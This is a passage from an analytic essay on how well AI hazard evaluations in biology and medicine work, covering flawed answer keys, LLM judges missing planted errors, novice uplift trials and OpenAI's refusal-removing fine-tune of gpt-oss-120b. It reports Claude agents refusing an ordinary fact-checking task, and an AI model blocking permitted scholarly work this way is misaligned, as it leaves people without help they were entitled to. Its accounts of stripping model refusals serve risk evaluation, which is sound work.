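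One partial remedy is to have more than one organisation do the testing. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, calls on the leading AI companies to let several outside organisations work inside them, and to encourage those organisations to publish where their conclusions differ. Like a second grader, a second organisation could reach a different verdict on the same withheld answers, which would warn outsiders that one of the verdicts may be wrong. This would not reveal mistakes that experts at both organisations had been trained to overlook.

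## Can a program or another AI model do the checking?

Programs and AI models can do much of the checking. A good LLM judge agrees with experts about as often as experts agree with one another, and it can grade thousands of answers overnight. But that agreement is an average, and automatic graders often overlook a single serious error, such as a wrong dose, in an otherwise good answer. They also need specialists to write the answer key or list of criteria, and specialists make mistakes too.

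### Answer keys and their errors

The simplest automatic grader compares a model's answer with a stored one and marks it right or wrong. If the answer is a formula or a short phrase, an LLM judge usually decides whether the two mean the same thing. Judges can do this well when the stored answer is precise. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to decide whether a model's formula matched a published one. Five experts judged a sample of the same cases without seeing GPT-4.1's verdicts, and its agreement with them fell within the range of their agreement with each other.

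None of this helps if the stored answer is wrong. Humanity's Last Exam is a widely used set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation, audited the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images, using independent specialists and an AI agent that searches the literature. According to *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation.

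The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the questions' first reviewers spent only a few minutes on each one and did not have to check its accuracy in full. The exam's own paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), describes a five-minute limit on review. It gives a lower error estimate, with experts disputing 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health, or 25% if one dissenting expert is enough. Even 18% is large for a test on which leading models may differ by only a few points.

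Haste is only part of the explanation. The exam's creators kept questions that models at the time got wrong, and a model will nearly always be marked wrong on a question whose official answer is false. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have wrong official answers, and models correctly answer 80% of the rest. Out of 1,000 submissions, the filter keeps all 50 with wrong answers but only 190 of the 950 with right ones. The selection alone raises the share of wrong answers from 5% to 21%. Any test that keeps only questions that models get wrong has this problem.

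Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked the whole exam using outside specialists, repeated attempts by several AI models, and a final decision by their own experts. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some repairs affected only the worked explanation, which doesn't count towards a model's score. Where they had changed the question or the answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%. Models' scores on the full exam typically rose by 7 to 10 points.

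Some of that rise may come from the method of repair. Disagreement between the models and the key helped show which questions needed attention, so wrong answers they shared were less likely to be noticed. Still, experts made the final decisions, and a rise of 38 points is too large to dismiss as an artefact. Many of the earlier models' apparent errors on these questions were evidently errors in the key.

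### Rubrics applied by an LLM judge

For longer answers, testers often give an LLM judge the question, the model's answer and an expert-written rubric. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program adds up the points. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, written by 262 physicians, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark modelled partly on HealthBench.

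The scoring rule, as Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, describe it, is

score = (points for all criteria met, including negative ones) / (maximum possible positive points).

Suppose a rubric for a custard recipe gives 5 points for adding the hot milk slowly, 3 for the right temperature and 2 for straining, and subtracts 4 for boiling the mixture once the eggs are in. A recipe that gets the milk and the temperature right but skips the straining and boils the custard scores (5 + 3 − 4) / 10, or 0.4, even though following it produces scrambled egg.

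OpenAI tested its judge, GPT-4.1, against 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 on macro F1, a measure with a maximum of 1 that gives equal weight to criteria met and criteria missed, which was within the range of the physicians' own scores. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 matched or beat the physicians' average agreement in five of seven subject areas. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a newer open-weight judge scored 0.698 on the same material, slightly above the physicians' 0.672.

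These results are good, but the physicians' verdicts covered only 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations, whereas most of HealthBench's criteria apply to just one. A model that judges one kind of task well can also do worse on others. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports that agreement between model judges and people was 0.82 to 0.93 on structured work such as extracting facts from records, but 0.47 to 0.71 on diagnosis and safety. Physicians agreed with one another only slightly more on those harder tasks.

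A judge can also agree with experts as often as they agree with each other and still miss the worst errors. Suppose 10 answers in 100 contain a subtle but fatal mistake, and two experts each independently catch 80% of these mistakes. They then agree on 68% of those 10 answers. If they agree on 75% of the other 90, they agree on about 74 answers in 100. A judge that misses every fatal mistake but agrees with each expert on 80% of the other answers also agrees with each expert about 74 times in 100, so a published agreement rate would make it look as good as a specialist.

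Changing the judge can also change the scores. When *MeditronFO* regraded the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a different judge, the model's score on one part of HealthBench was 6.4 points below OpenAI's published figure. On two other parts, the model scored higher with brief reasoning than OpenAI had reported for it with long reasoning. The shift differed between kinds of criteria, so no single correction would remove it. A tuned model and its original therefore need the same judge, ideally one that people have checked on both models' answers. In *ClinConsensus*, two groups of physicians agreed poorly on about 6% of cases for some models and on over 28% for others.

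Rubrics also depend on the country they were written for. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese medicine, changing details such as emergency numbers and the names and ingredients of drugs, and compared the result with a plain translation. The models' ranking stayed much the same, but the judge's verdict changed on 17.7% of the modified criteria, against 7.3% when it graded the same material twice. A ranking can therefore look sound even when many of the individual verdicts behind it are wrong. Two physicians who graded answers for the Japanese version agreed on only 75.6% of criteria (a kappa of 0.51), so the standard for judging those verdicts was itself uncertain.

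Some disagreement between physicians is avoidable. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Describing the case more fully should help both human and automatic graders, but probably only a little, because these gaps explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

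### What happened when researchers planted errors

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what rubric scores overlook. They took answers to medical questions from OpenAI's o3 model and used another model to insert one error into each. The errors were of 13 kinds, including wrong doses, wrong diagnoses, invented evidence and missing steps. An LLM judge then scored both versions of each answer with the same rubric. Twelve clinical reviewers examined a sample of the pairs, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged the error serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

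Most often, the score did not change. In one case, an answer with a hundredfold overdose scored about the same as the safe version. Farrow and colleagues report the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, counting each tie as half a win. Perfect detection would give 1 and random guessing 0.5. HealthBench's rubrics reached 0.599. If 60% of pairs had tied, for example, the original would have won about 30% of the time and the altered answer 10%. On HealthBench Professional, a version with about two criteria per question instead of eleven, the result was close to chance.

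Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds were among the errors that reviewers most agreed were serious, and among those that rubrics detected worst. This is because a physician writing criteria for a headache question can expect a good answer to suggest a painkiller, but can't predict which of the many numbers in an answer a model will get wrong. Criteria that named a specific fact were responsible for most of the rubrics' usefulness. In a separate experiment, Farrow and colleagues removed such criteria from a set of rubrics, and the share of ties on the hardest errors rose from 3.6% to 39%.

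The experiment used planted errors, and the errors a model makes on its own might be easier or harder to detect. The original answers may also have contained unnoticed errors. But ties were still the most common result when either of two other models replaced the judge, so one weak judge doesn't explain the failure, and even a better judge can't deduct points for something the rubric doesn't cover.

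### Choosing the better of two answers

A pairwise judge receives a question and two answers and returns a win, a loss or a tie, without needing a rubric. A program then converts many verdicts into a ranking. Testers usually randomise which answer comes first, because judges can favour one position. The method is inexpensive and works for questions with no single right answer, but the verdicts can depend on anything, including an answer's length or tone.

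Doll and colleagues used this method on their German medical models, whose preference scores rose before their knowledge did. They chose GPT-5-mini as the judge because it agreed well with the strongest model available to them and cost less. That agreement shows the cheaper judge could fairly replace the expensive one, but not that either agreed with a physician. The models' HealthBench results followed medical knowledge more closely than the preference scores did, which suggests that physicians' criteria give less credit for style.

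Style can mislead people in the same way. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested several models on a Polish legal examination. Some of the drafts, especially GPT-4.1's, looked professionally written to non-experts. Across all the models, factual correctness averaged 72% and legal reasoning accuracy was below 40%. When another model graded the work, its marks differed substantially from those of the examiners, who were experienced judges and members of the appeal chamber.

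LLM judges have done better in other comparisons. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each of 10 pairs of AI-written research reports. An LLM judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. With only 10 pairs, the judge's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. Beating the experts' 58% is also a modest achievement, since guessing would give 50%.

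In *TASTE*, a study from a different field, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose one AI safety research proposal from each of 92 pairs. The best model matched experienced researchers' preferences on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way.

Judges can also score answers one at a time. *InsightPro* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra's scores for 72 research ideas with those of three experts. The model's scores had an average correlation of 0.59 with the experts' scores, while the experts' scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with each other. The model did about as well as the experts on every quality except soundness, on which the experts also agreed least. A judge can apparently recognise a novel or important idea about as well as a specialist but be worse at recognising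 that it won't work.

Agreement among several LLM judges is not enough reason to trust them. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric made LLM judges agree more with one another but not with people. The judges may have come to make the same mistakes.

### Checking claims against papers

A program can check whether a cited article exists by looking it up in a catalogue. This would expose an invented 1998 article on why bread browns. But if a model cites a real article on browning to support a claim about how long bread keeps, the lookup will succeed, and a person or program will have to read the article to find that it doesn't support the claim. Even an article that does support the claim may be wrong, or may describe a different kind of bread.

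Farrow and colleagues tested an automatic fact-checker on 380 pairs of answers that had tied on their rubrics. The program split each answer into separate claims, turned each claim into a search query and checked whether the evidence it retrieved supported the claim. It selected 88.7% of the planted errors as claims to check and labelled 87.5% of these as unsupported, so it caught about 78% of the errors that the rubrics had missed, including many wrong doses.

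However, the program also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers, and nobody established how many of those flags were justified. If none were, the program would be wrongly flagging about 55% of sound answers. In a batch of 100 answers with 10 faulty ones, it would then flag about 50 sound answers and at most 10 faulty ones. More than four in five flagged answers would be false alarms, and a specialist would have to sort them out.

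The test didn't cover missing steps, which give a program no claim to look up. It also used a new search for evidence instead of the articles an answer cited, so it doesn't show how reliably a program can detect when a real citation fails to support a claim. An LLM judge asked to find invented evidence without searching caught 90.6% of the planted fabrications, but it often called real studies invented, especially those published after its training ended. Searching a catalogue is a better way to check whether a study exists.

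In biosecurity, models may also refuse to do the checking. In his review *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Stephen Turner (2026), a data scientist at the University of Virginia, describes giving a group of Claude agents an early draft, the bibliography and copies of the cited papers, and asking them to check every statement and statistic. This worked well until the agents began refusing because of the subject. Nearly every model he tried refused, so he finished the checking by hand, rereading the draft repeatedly.

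This is one person's experience, and Turner gives no count of the refusals or of the errors the agents found before they stopped. But it shows that safeguards against misuse can block an ordinary scholarly task. The claims left unchecked are also unlikely to be random. The most sensitive claims will probably be the first that a model refuses to check, and those are often the ones that matter most in a hazard test.

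### Which errors still need a specialist or an experiment

How far a program can go depends on the kind of error.

| Error in the answer | Automatic check | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | Look it up in a catalogue | Deciding whether a real article supports the claim, in difficult cases |
| Wrong value | Compare it with an answer key or published sources | Choosing between sources that differ, and correcting the key |
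| Missing step | Look for it, if a specialist has listed it | Noticing a step that nobody listed |
| Sound advice that fails in the case at hand | Apply any conditions written into the rubric | Seeing that an unlisted circumstance changes the answer |
| Procedure that does not work | Run it, if it is software | Trying it in a kitchen, clinic or laboratory |

Software is the easiest case to check automatically. If a bioinformatics assistant gives the wrong command, running it on test data will often reveal the mistake without an expert or a judge. Laboratory procedures can't be checked this way, and for hazardous ones a specialist's opinion has to suffice.

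Automatic grading can still save specialists a lot of time, provided they also read some of the answers that the program passed. In Farrow and colleagues' experiment, most of the altered answers kept their original scores, so a specialist who relied on low scores to find errors would not have read them.

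## Do language models add to what the published literature already offers?

Language models seem to add something, but how much depends on the task. In trials of general-purpose models, beginners answered far more biology questions correctly with a model than with the internet alone. Any gain in laboratory work was too small or too uncertain for the trials to establish. None of the trials included a model fine-tuned on scientific papers, so they don't show what fine-tuning adds.

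### Two subtractions

Marginal hazard is a difference. If H is the harm to be expected when people have a given set of resources, then

marginal hazard = H(literature and model) − H(literature alone),

where "literature" is shorthand for everything people could already use, including search engines. The contribution of fine-tuning is a different subtraction:

contribution of fine-tuning = H(literature and tuned model) − H(literature and untuned model).

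Suppose H is 10 with the literature alone, 14 with the literature and an untuned model, and 15 with the literature and a tuned model. The tuned model's marginal hazard is 5, but fine-tuning contributes 1 of that. A researcher who compared the tuned model with a search engine would measure the increase of 5 and could easily attribute all of it to the papers used for fine-tuning. A study without an internet-only group, such as the 2023 virology study, could measure only the total of 15.

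The baseline also rises once anyone can download the untuned model, because that model is now one of the resources people already have. The tuned model's marginal hazard then falls from 5 to 1, although nothing has become safer. A developer can therefore truthfully report a small marginal hazard for each new model while the total hazard keeps rising.

Nobody can measure H itself. An uplift trial measures how well volunteers do on a written or harmless substitute for the real work. In 2023, Gopal and colleagues argued, among other things, that models would lead more people to make an attempt. A trial can't detect that effect because the researchers ask every volunteer to try.

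### Does it matter if the facts are already public?

Sceptics argue that a model trained on public text can tell people only what is already public. Peppin and colleagues report that a US commission on biotechnology concluded in January 2024 that models of the time did not significantly raise the risk, because they offered nothing beyond what was on the internet. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) lends this some support. OpenAI's researchers found that risky biological information was easier to find online than they had expected. Since biological attacks have nevertheless been rare, they inferred that people were more likely to be held back by a lack of laboratory access or expertise.

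Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that models can already guide a motivated user. The usual reason for thinking models add to the published literature, given by Gopal and colleagues, is that they reduce the skill and time needed to find, understand and combine the relevant facts.

Sceptics are right that most of what language models offer is already in the published literature, but it doesn't follow that the models add nothing. Almost everything in a textbook is in older papers, yet students learn more from the textbook than from the papers. Someone could find any public fact, but a particular person might never come across it or might not understand it.

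The point about laboratory access and expertise is stronger, but it also proves less than it seems to. Suppose a person has a 50% chance of finding the right information, a 40% chance of understanding it and a 5% chance of carrying out the work. The chance of doing all three is 1%. If a model raises the first two chances to 90% and 80%, the overall chance becomes 3.6%. Of the people who get as far as the practical work, 19 in 20 still fail, but 3.6 times as many people succeed overall. The same result can be described as a gain of 2.6 percentage points, which sounds much less alarming.

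Either position could therefore be true even if all the information is public. They differ on how much a model improves the chances of finding and understanding the information, and on how low the chance of carrying out the work is. Trials can test both points.

### The early trials

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported one of the first trials with an internet-only group. The 45 participants, whose knowledge of biology and language models varied, worked in teams of three. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. On a nine-point scale for the quality of written plans, teams with one model scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored 0.56 points lower.

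Neither difference was statistically significant, but the trial was too small for that to be very reassuring. The p-value for the 0.12-point gap was 0.87, which implies a margin of error of roughly 1.4 points either way, so a real gain of 1.5 points is compatible with the data. The task was also so hard that every plan might have been deficient whatever the team used, which would hide a modest benefit.

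OpenAI ran a larger trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. An outside expert graded their answers to five written tasks without knowing who had used the model, and another expert confirmed the scores. With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. Answers were also more complete, though the researchers pointed out that a model tends to write more than a person who has found the same facts. They found no saving in time.

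OpenAI's researchers found that none of the gains was significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons, and correcting for that many lowers the usual 5% threshold to 0.1%. The researchers acknowledged in a footnote that the gain in accuracy would have been significant if they had tested only total accuracy. Such corrections reduce the risk of false alarms, but the researchers also noted that in a hazard test, missing a real danger may do far more harm than a false alarm.

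Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought that neither trial was conclusive and that both were more useful as a guide to designing better trials. That seems right. Many people later used the absence of a significant difference to argue that models were harmless, but trials of this size can't support that conclusion.

### A large gain at the computer

The best evidence that language models add something comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues. Over two months, ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written biology questions, alternating between using several leading models of mid-2025 and using only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds typically did one long programming or problem-solving task each, with or without models. The longest tasks allowed 13 hours.

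People did better with models on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, while experts without models scored 22.2%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so with more time they might have scored closer to the novices with models.

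On most of the tests, however, the best model scored higher alone than the novices did with models. On a molecular biology test, it scored 49.2%, compared with 25.3% for the novices. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. That exception is doubtful because a few participants had found some of the exam's questions online.

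In one set of tasks, everyone received the key published paper at the start, and using a model no longer gave people an advantage. People with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, which Zhang and colleagues consider statistically similar. They suggest that providing the paper changed the task from finding the right source to interpreting it.

If that explanation is right, much of the gain on the other tasks came from help with finding information, and the sceptics are wrong to assume people already have whatever is public. Anyone who had collected papers to fine-tune a model would then already have done the work that models help with most. But this is one task, and an accidental omission from the participants' instructions and some model refusals affected its results.

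Another analysis in the same paper points to a different cause. An AI model read the participants' responses and estimated that those with models corrected major errors 37 percentage points more often (95% interval 6 to 67). But participants rarely rated finding errors as the most useful kind of help, and most often chose explanations of concepts. The trial is fairly convincing evidence that models helped, but it doesn't show which kind of help mattered.

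A small study of a harmless task suggests that models can also save time when people already have the paper. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), five participants tried to reproduce the computational results of 20 published papers, with or without AI agents. They worked faster with agents and recovered better when they got stuck. The participants were co-authors of the study and knew when they were using an agent, which could have influenced the result. No one established whether the reproductions were correct, so some of the faster work may have been wrong.

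### An uncertain gain in the laboratory

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, gave a harmless three-day task to ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with ChatGPT succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four with ChatGPT and three without it had succeeded.

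If the model made no difference, its users would still have a first-attempt lead at least this large about one time in four. After two attempts, they would lead by one or more half the time. Specialists also helped participants who were stuck, which probably narrowed any gap. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the work as a pilot and emphasize observing how people use a model more than comparing success rates.

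Hong and colleagues ran a much larger trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They gave 153 novices access to a laboratory and told them what to achieve, but not how. The model group could use leading models from three companies as well as the internet. The main outcome was completing three linked tasks. Of the 77 people with models, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The researchers assessing the results did not know who had used models.

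After seeing the results, the researchers devised an analysis that pooled all five tasks in the trial. Its estimate was more favourable, with models raising success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean that models made people less successful, to 2.62. The estimated probability of any benefit was 85.5%.

For the whole sequence of linked tasks, the analysis gave a ratio of 1.32 rather than 1.42, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. At the rate in the trial, about 66 of 1,000 novices with only the internet would complete the sequence. With models, the best estimate is 87, but anything from about 45 to 155 would fit the data reasonably well, which is a wide range for judging whether models are safe.

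The range is wide because few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size would have only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds.

Partial progress gave clearer signs of a benefit. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, though these steps are not independent evidence, because everyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. In one task, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

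Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes in a post published by METR (2026), which tests AI systems, that the result surprised most of the experts and skilled forecasters who had made predictions. Several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. Righetti also warns that such trials may understate what people could eventually do, since participants can be slow to learn how to use a model. For example, 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work for the model to examine.

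Four new leading models appeared while the trial was running. Righetti therefore proposes running trials about twice a year, alongside quicker tests for each release. Developers would tighten their safeguards if a trial found a problem. He notes that this would not work for a release that can't be reversed. An open-weight release can't be reversed, so a trial would have to finish before the weights are published to be of much use.

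### Who was misled by false answers?

Some false answers are easy to notice. During early preparations for the Los Alamos pilot, volunteers using a version of ChatGPT often got instructions to press a red button that their equipment did not have. The o1 version that participants used in the pilot seemed to solve this problem, but its answers were so long that sorting through them slowed people down.

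Novices in the larger trial had more trouble with answers that looked reasonable. In one task they had to choose the right materials from a list, and the models often recommended the wrong ones. Novices with models made their first requests sooner than those without, but were no more likely to request the right materials.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the model group's conversations and notebooks. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had requested the correct ones. But many had requested several options, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. By the final attempt, 27 of the 60 were using the wrong materials and another four a wrong method. The other 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them did.

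Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate for the practical work was about 21% if 56 people had the right plan, but about 41% if only 29 did. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that bad advice caused some of the failures that had looked like a lack of hands-on skill. They also found that several of the mistakes no longer occur with 2026 models, so repeating the trial could show a larger gain.

The reanalysis has limits. The people who chose correctly may have been more capable in general, in which case the others would have failed more often even with the right materials. The counts also cover only the model group. Beginners with a search engine make wrong choices too, so we can't assume that a model misled all 27 people. Showing that it did would require recoding the internet-only group's notebooks just as carefully.

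In the computer-based trial, 83.1% of participants with models tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. But people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Models working alone usually did better than novices using them, so the novices were probably rejecting some correct answers along with false ones, or failing to get the models' best answers. Even when novices said they were 100% sure, they were right only about 45% of the time with models and 35% without.

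Deferring to a model may still be a bad policy in the laboratory. A wrong answer in a test loses one mark, but a wrong choice of materials can waste days of work and may go unnoticed until the end. Zhang and colleagues suggest that misleading answers could deter a misuser more effectively than refusals, because they raise the misuser's confidence while misdirecting their effort. This is a hypothesis, since no group in their trial received deliberately misleading answers.

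### Does experience help?

Specialists would plausibly notice more errors, and Hong and colleagues offer this as one reason why models do better on tests than they do for beginners. Specialists can also ask more precise questions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that the size of any gain may depend on what the user already knows, and that experts may benefit when they move into a neighbouring discipline.

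The trials provide little direct evidence on whether expertise changes how much models help. In the one laboratory task where the researchers could check, prior experience of biology made no clear difference, but all the participants were novices, so there was little experience to compare. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, the experts gained more than three times as much accuracy as the students. However, the experts had a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse risky questions, while the students had the standard version and lost time trying to get past its refusals. The gap could reflect expertise, the different versions or chance.

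More recent evidence suggests that experts do gain from models in written planning. Anthropic reported in 2026 that biologists with doctorates scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but graders considered none of the plans fully viable. The result doesn't show that the experts caught more of the model's errors. To test that, researchers would have to give experts and novices the same model and task, and record which false answers each group acted on.

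No one has made such a comparison in a laboratory. Righetti considers trials with experts essential but harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success is harder to define for original research than for an established procedure.

### Which sceptical claims have later results overtaken?

When Peppin and colleagues reviewed this evidence in December 2024, they found no significant gain in any study that compared models with the internet and reported enough detail to judge. They concluded that the models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk from access to information and planning. That was a fair reading of four studies that were small or reported little detail, but it is now out of date because both novices and experts have since shown significant gains in computer-based or written work.

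They also complained that the field relied on small samples and weak methods. The trial by Hong and colleagues answers much of this complaint, since the researchers registered their main outcome in advance, assigned people at random and kept the assessors from knowing who had used models. But given the success rates, the trial was still too small to remove the uncertainty.

Peppin and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested whether better access to information led to success at later, practical stages. The two laboratory trials have begun to test this, and their results are closer to the sceptical position than the computer-based results. Neither trial covered the whole process. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so even the participants who succeeded had not shown that they could do everything unaided.

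The most disputed sceptical claim is that practical skill remains a major barrier. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that biosecurity specialists rely too heavily on this claim. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people acquire through practice and can't easily write down. The evidence so far is mixed. One laboratory task was easier than the researchers expected. They thought it would depend on tacit knowledge, but more than half of the internet-only novices succeeded. Yet nearly everyone failed to complete the full sequence, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that some skills are easier to learn by watching.

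The review is weaker on specialised models. Peppin and colleagues wrote that general models still had trouble outperforming models built for a particular field, but in medicine, the comparisons by Jeong and others mostly found the reverse.

They urged researchers to pay more attention to models trained or fine-tuned for biology, instead of treating every general-purpose model as the main concern, and this recommendation has held up better. Later trials have still used general-purpose models. Hong and colleagues mention newer biology-specific systems that make fewer errors on some of the relevant work, but these appeared after their trial.

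## Does fine-tuning increase the hazard?

Fine-tuning can greatly raise a model's scores on hazard tests, but published experiments don't show that training on scientific papers is the cause. The most detailed experiment is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. Most of the gain in biology came from ending the model's refusals and letting it browse the web. After fine-tuning, the model was at best slightly ahead of other open-weight models of the time and still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

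### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Developers of earlier open-weight models typically estimated the risk of misuse by reporting how often a model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that refusal rates apply only to the released version, which other people can alter. They therefore trained a copy of gpt-oss-120b to score as high as they could on biology tests and measured its performance. They assumed an adversary with technical skill and ample money who couldn't build such a model from scratch. OpenAI did not release the altered copy.

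OpenAI wanted to know whether this copy of gpt-oss reached "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful extra help towards creating a known biological threat. This was a real possibility, since OpenAI had begun treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology a few weeks earlier. It also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would add much to what people could do with existing open-weight models, which is a narrow form of marginal hazard.

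The table below gives results on four internal tests. The comparison model was o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. Wallace and colleagues used a version that did not refuse.

| Test | Expert score | Tuned gpt-oss compared with experts | Tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about biological threats | About 20% | Higher | Lower |
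| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge | 80% | Lower | One point higher |
| Finding errors in published protocols | 54% | Lower | Lower |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Lower | Lower |

The experts' 80% on tacit knowledge was scored using their most common answer to each question, which is usually better than one person's answer. An individual expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%. Every model in the comparison scored higher than that, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

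Wallace and colleagues describe 54% on the published-protocols task as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, while the model card describes it as the experts' consensus. The discrepancy does not change the result, because no model reached even the median expert's score, which the card gives as 42%. The tuned gpt-oss was therefore worse at this task than a typical scientist with a doctorate and laboratory experience.

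The long written questions are the only test on which the tuned model beat the expert score in the table, but their results are also the hardest to interpret. An LLM judge graded the answers against detailed rubrics, which OpenAI adjusted after comparing the judge's grades with those of a single biosecurity expert. Farrow and colleagues planted serious errors in medical answers and LLM judges missed many of them, so a high score on the written questions doesn't show that a person could safely rely on the answers.

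The one-point lead over o3 is weak evidence of a real difference. On the same test, o3 ranks first in the model card, probably because Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss and the card reports results for the released one. Differences this small can also easily arise by chance. On the unpublished protocols, where OpenAI used 52 questions, one question is worth nearly two points.

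SecureBio also ran four tests of its own. The tuned gpt-oss averaged about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model that could also browse the web. Overall, SecureBio still rated the tuned model below o3 in reliability and depth, but that rating also covered longer tasks and questioning by hand, on which a model can do worse than one would expect from its scores on short questions.

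### How the results informed the release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the tuned model had not reached High. The model's weakness on protocols seems to have been the main reason. METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods before the release, notes that o3 had by then passed the expert scores on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all except the one on finding errors in published protocols. An early version of that test overstated what models could do, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all of them. The model card adds that gpt-oss handles only text, which limits its use for laboratory work that depends on vision.

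Outsiders can see that gpt-oss fell short of experts on protocols, but they can't tell whether a somewhat better score would have stopped the release. METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for High, including which expert scores a model would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance and that it also weighs threat models, safeguards and other evidence, but it didn't disclose the thresholds.

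METR's review was useful but narrow. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, and METR considers five of the six most urgent fully implemented. Reviewers could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. They worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

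The review also did not cover organisations with more resources than OpenAI's imagined adversary. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the result. Such a company could unintentionally raise the hazard, and others could start from its version instead of OpenAI's.

OpenAI found it easier to decide whether gpt-oss was far ahead of other open-weight models. At first it compared the model mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during testing, and OpenAI concluded that both were competitive with the tuned gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues write that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance what the best models could do.

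The clearest exception was the test on unpublished protocols, where gpt-oss did significantly better than all three comparison models. It did so both before and after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning did not cause its lead.

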